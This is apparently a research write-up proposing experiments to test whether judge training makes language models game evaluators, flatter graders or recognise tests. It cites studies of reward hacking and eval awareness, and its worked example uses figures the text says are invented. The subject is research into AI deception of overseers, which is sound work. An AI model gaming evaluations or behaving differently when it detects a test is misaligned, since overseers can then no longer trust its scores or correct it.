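It is hard to say which of these choices is worth making, because nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether judge training makes a model more likely to game evaluations or better at recognising tests. The experiment by Jiao and colleagues comes closest, but it measured only correctness and so couldn't detect gaming.

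*Model Organisms of Eval Awareness* (Africa, 2026) proposes something close to the missing test for evaluation awareness. A model would learn to read transcripts and estimate the probability that each came from a test. Whenever it was confidently wrong, the researchers would rewrite the transcript to remove the cues it seemed to rely on, then train the model again. They would then distil the ability into a smaller model and measure how much of it remained. The proposal has no results, and its model would be trained directly to recognise tests, as few judges are.

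In an early design for studying gaming, Atla, a company that trains judge models, planned to vary what a model is told about its judge. The model would hear the truth about which model was judging it in one set of conversations, a falsehood in another, and nothing in a third, for comparison. The judge wouldn't know about any of this. Three Atla staff devised the experiment at a weekend research sprint organised by the UK's AI Safety Institute, and the company described it in December 2024. Atla's post gave no results.

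In the post's example, the protocol always tells the model that its judge is Llama 3.1, but the actual judge is sometimes Llama 3.1 and sometimes Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Llama is more generous, scores will be higher when the information is true, whatever the model does. Pairing every judge with every statement about who is judging would easily fix this. A harder problem is that the protocol measures only scores, so it can't distinguish a model that writes better answers for a judge it understands from one that flatters the judge. It also tests models without training them further, so it can't show what judge training adds.

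### Four copies of one model

A direct test would start from four copies of the same model.

- The judge copy trains to grade transcripts.
- The shuffled copy trains on the same transcripts, but with the grades mixed up among answers to the same question.
- The answer copy trains to write answers to the same questions, on as many tokens.
- The untrained copy stays as it was.

The shuffled copy controls for the effects of reading the grading material. A model that has processed thousands of rubrics and test transcripts might change even if it never learned to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses controls of this kind, which change only the labels and keep the prompts, their order, the number of examples and the training budget the same. The researchers should shuffle the grades within each question so that each answer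 is equally likely to receive any of them. Some answers will keep their own grade by chance, and the researchers should allow this. If every grade had to change, the best answer would always get a lower grade than it deserved, and the shuffled copy could learn from that.

Another of that paper's controls trains on the original model's own choices. Similarly, a fifth copy in this experiment could train to reproduce the grades it would have given anyway, which would give it practice in grading without teaching it a new standard. This control would be useful because a copy trained on shuffled grades may stop reasoning carefully if reasoning doesn't help it match the grades.

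Matching the number of target tokens is slightly tricky. If a grade is one token and an answer is 500, then 100,000 grades contain only as many tokens as 200 answers. It would be easier to use RL, let the copy trained as a judge reason before it grades, and match the number of tokens each copy writes during training. RL is also the method most likely to produce an effect. If it does, the researchers should repeat the experiment with SFT and with an adapter that they remove before testing.

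The grades should have a known flaw, such as higher scores for long and confident answers, so that there is something to game. Before measuring anything else, the researchers should check that the judge copy grades new transcripts better than the other copies do, because otherwise the experiment hasn't tested the argument.

### What to measure

**Inflation.** Each copy answers new questions. An evaluator applies the flawed standard from the judge copy's training, and independent raters assess the same answers. For each copy, the inflation is

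I = (S − S₀) − (Q − Q₀)

where S is the evaluator's average score, Q is the independent rating, and S₀ and Q₀ are the same two figures for the untrained copy. The two scales have to match, so the researchers should first convert them to have the same average and spread on the untrained copy's answers.

The two ratings can differ greatly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), RL against rubrics lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a separate set of health questions from 54.1 to 26.0, while SFT raised it to 66.3.

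The raters should have nothing in common with the evaluator. When *Judging the Judges* replaced GPT-4o-mini with an evaluator from another family, the score of a policy trained with GPT-4o as its judge fell from 33.5 to 28.5. The score of a policy trained with a DeepSeek judge hardly changed (33.8 to 33.2).

The raters also should not use the same rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified nearly 13,000 rubric items and found that about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, while less than 9% rewarded them for leaving something out. A long answer with several false claims can do well under such a rubric. People who judge the whole answer and check its facts would be best, though expensive.

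**Test recognition.** Each copy reads transcripts and estimates whether each came from a test. None of these tests should have appeared in its training. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) contains 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, which would be enough to start with. But 76% of its tests are chats rather than coding sessions, compared with 56% of its real use. A model that called every chat a test and every coding session real would get an AUC of 0.60 from that difference alone, so the researchers should report results for chats and coding separately. The benchmark collects new test transcripts from each model it evaluates, but here all four copies should also read one shared set, so that any difference in their scores on it comes from the copies and not the transcripts.

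Asking a model about tests can make it think of them, as Africa warns, so the researchers should also count its unprompted remarks about being tested during ordinary tasks. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

**Sensitivity to the grader.** The researchers can measure the grader gap with the least compute by stating conflicting coding preferences for the grader and the user in the prompt, then swapping them. A model may recognize this as a test, so they should confirm any important result with the invented-document method from *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, which uses about 20 million tokens per model version. Three coding styles and two directions of conflict make six versions of each copy, so four copies would need about 480 million tokens.

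### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented. Scores and quality are out of 100, and the grader gap is in percentage points.

| Copy | Evaluator's score | Independent quality | Inflation | Test recognition (AUC) | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60 | 60 | – | 0.70 | 5 |
| Answer | 67 | 66 | 1 | 0.71 | 7 |
| Shuffled | 61 | 60 | 1 | 0.76 | 5 |
| Judge | 72 | 64 | 8 | 0.77 | 15 |

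The judge copy's score rose by 12 points but its quality rose by only 4, so the other 8 points were inflation. The copy trained on shuffled grades had only 1 point of inflation, so about 7 of the 8 points depend on learning the real grades. Ordinary training doesn't explain those 7 points, because the answer copy improved more in quality with almost no inflation. The larger grader gap suggests that the judge copy was responding to what it believed about its grader, which would support premise 3. Test recognition rose almost as much with shuffled grades, so the copies probably learned about tests from reading the transcripts. The developer could address that by leaving tests out of the transcripts.

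Whether 7 points is a lot depends on how much results vary between repeated training runs. Suppose inflation has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs of the same recipe. With five runs of each copy, the standard error of the difference between two copies is 3 × √(2/5), or about 1.9 points, so a difference of 7 would be clear but a difference of 2 could easily be noise. With one run of each, the standard error would be about 4.2 points, and even a difference of 7 could be noise.

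Other results would point to other conclusions.

- If the judge copy's quality rose by as much as its score, it would have put its knowledge to honest use, and premise 3 would fail.
- If it had the same inflation but a grader gap of only 5, it would probably have adopted the evaluator's tastes as a habit. Its scores would still mislead, but changing its beliefs about the grader wouldn't help.
- If the shuffled copy had as much inflation as the judge copy, the cause would be something in the rubrics and transcripts, or in the practice of grading, and not the grades.
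- If the answer copy had as much, keeping models away from judging would achieve little.
- If the judge copy graded better and nothing else changed, premise 2 would look false for this recipe, or the model might have the ability to game without the inclination.

The researchers could separate the two possibilities in the last case by telling every copy to get the highest score it can. If the judge copy then inflated its scores much more than the untrained copy did, it would have the knowledge and skill to game its scores but not the disposition. That should worry a developer who plans to give the model a lot more RL, because o3's tendency to side with graders grew over such a run.

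### Students of the four copies

To test premise 4, the researchers would have each copy answer the same new questions, train a fresh copy of the original model on each set of answers, and repeat all three measurements. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the judge copy's student has an inflation of 5 and the shuffled copy's student has 1. Then 4 of the 7 points that judge training added to the teacher would have passed to the student. But a student that copies long answers will write long answers, so this alone wouldn't show that any knowledge about graders had passed on. A grader gap well above 5 in the student would be much better evidence. The evaluator also shouldn't be one of the teachers, since judges tend to favour students that write like them.

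The other two routes need separate runs. For rewards, each copy would grade the answers of a new policy. This comparison is less clean because the shuffled copy would judge poorly, so its policy might learn less of everything, including gaming. For inherited weights, the researchers would give all four copies the same ordinary post-training and then measure them again. If the judge copy's inflation fell from 8 to 2 but its grader gap stayed at 15, post-training would have removed most of the padding but left the model just as likely to follow its next grader.
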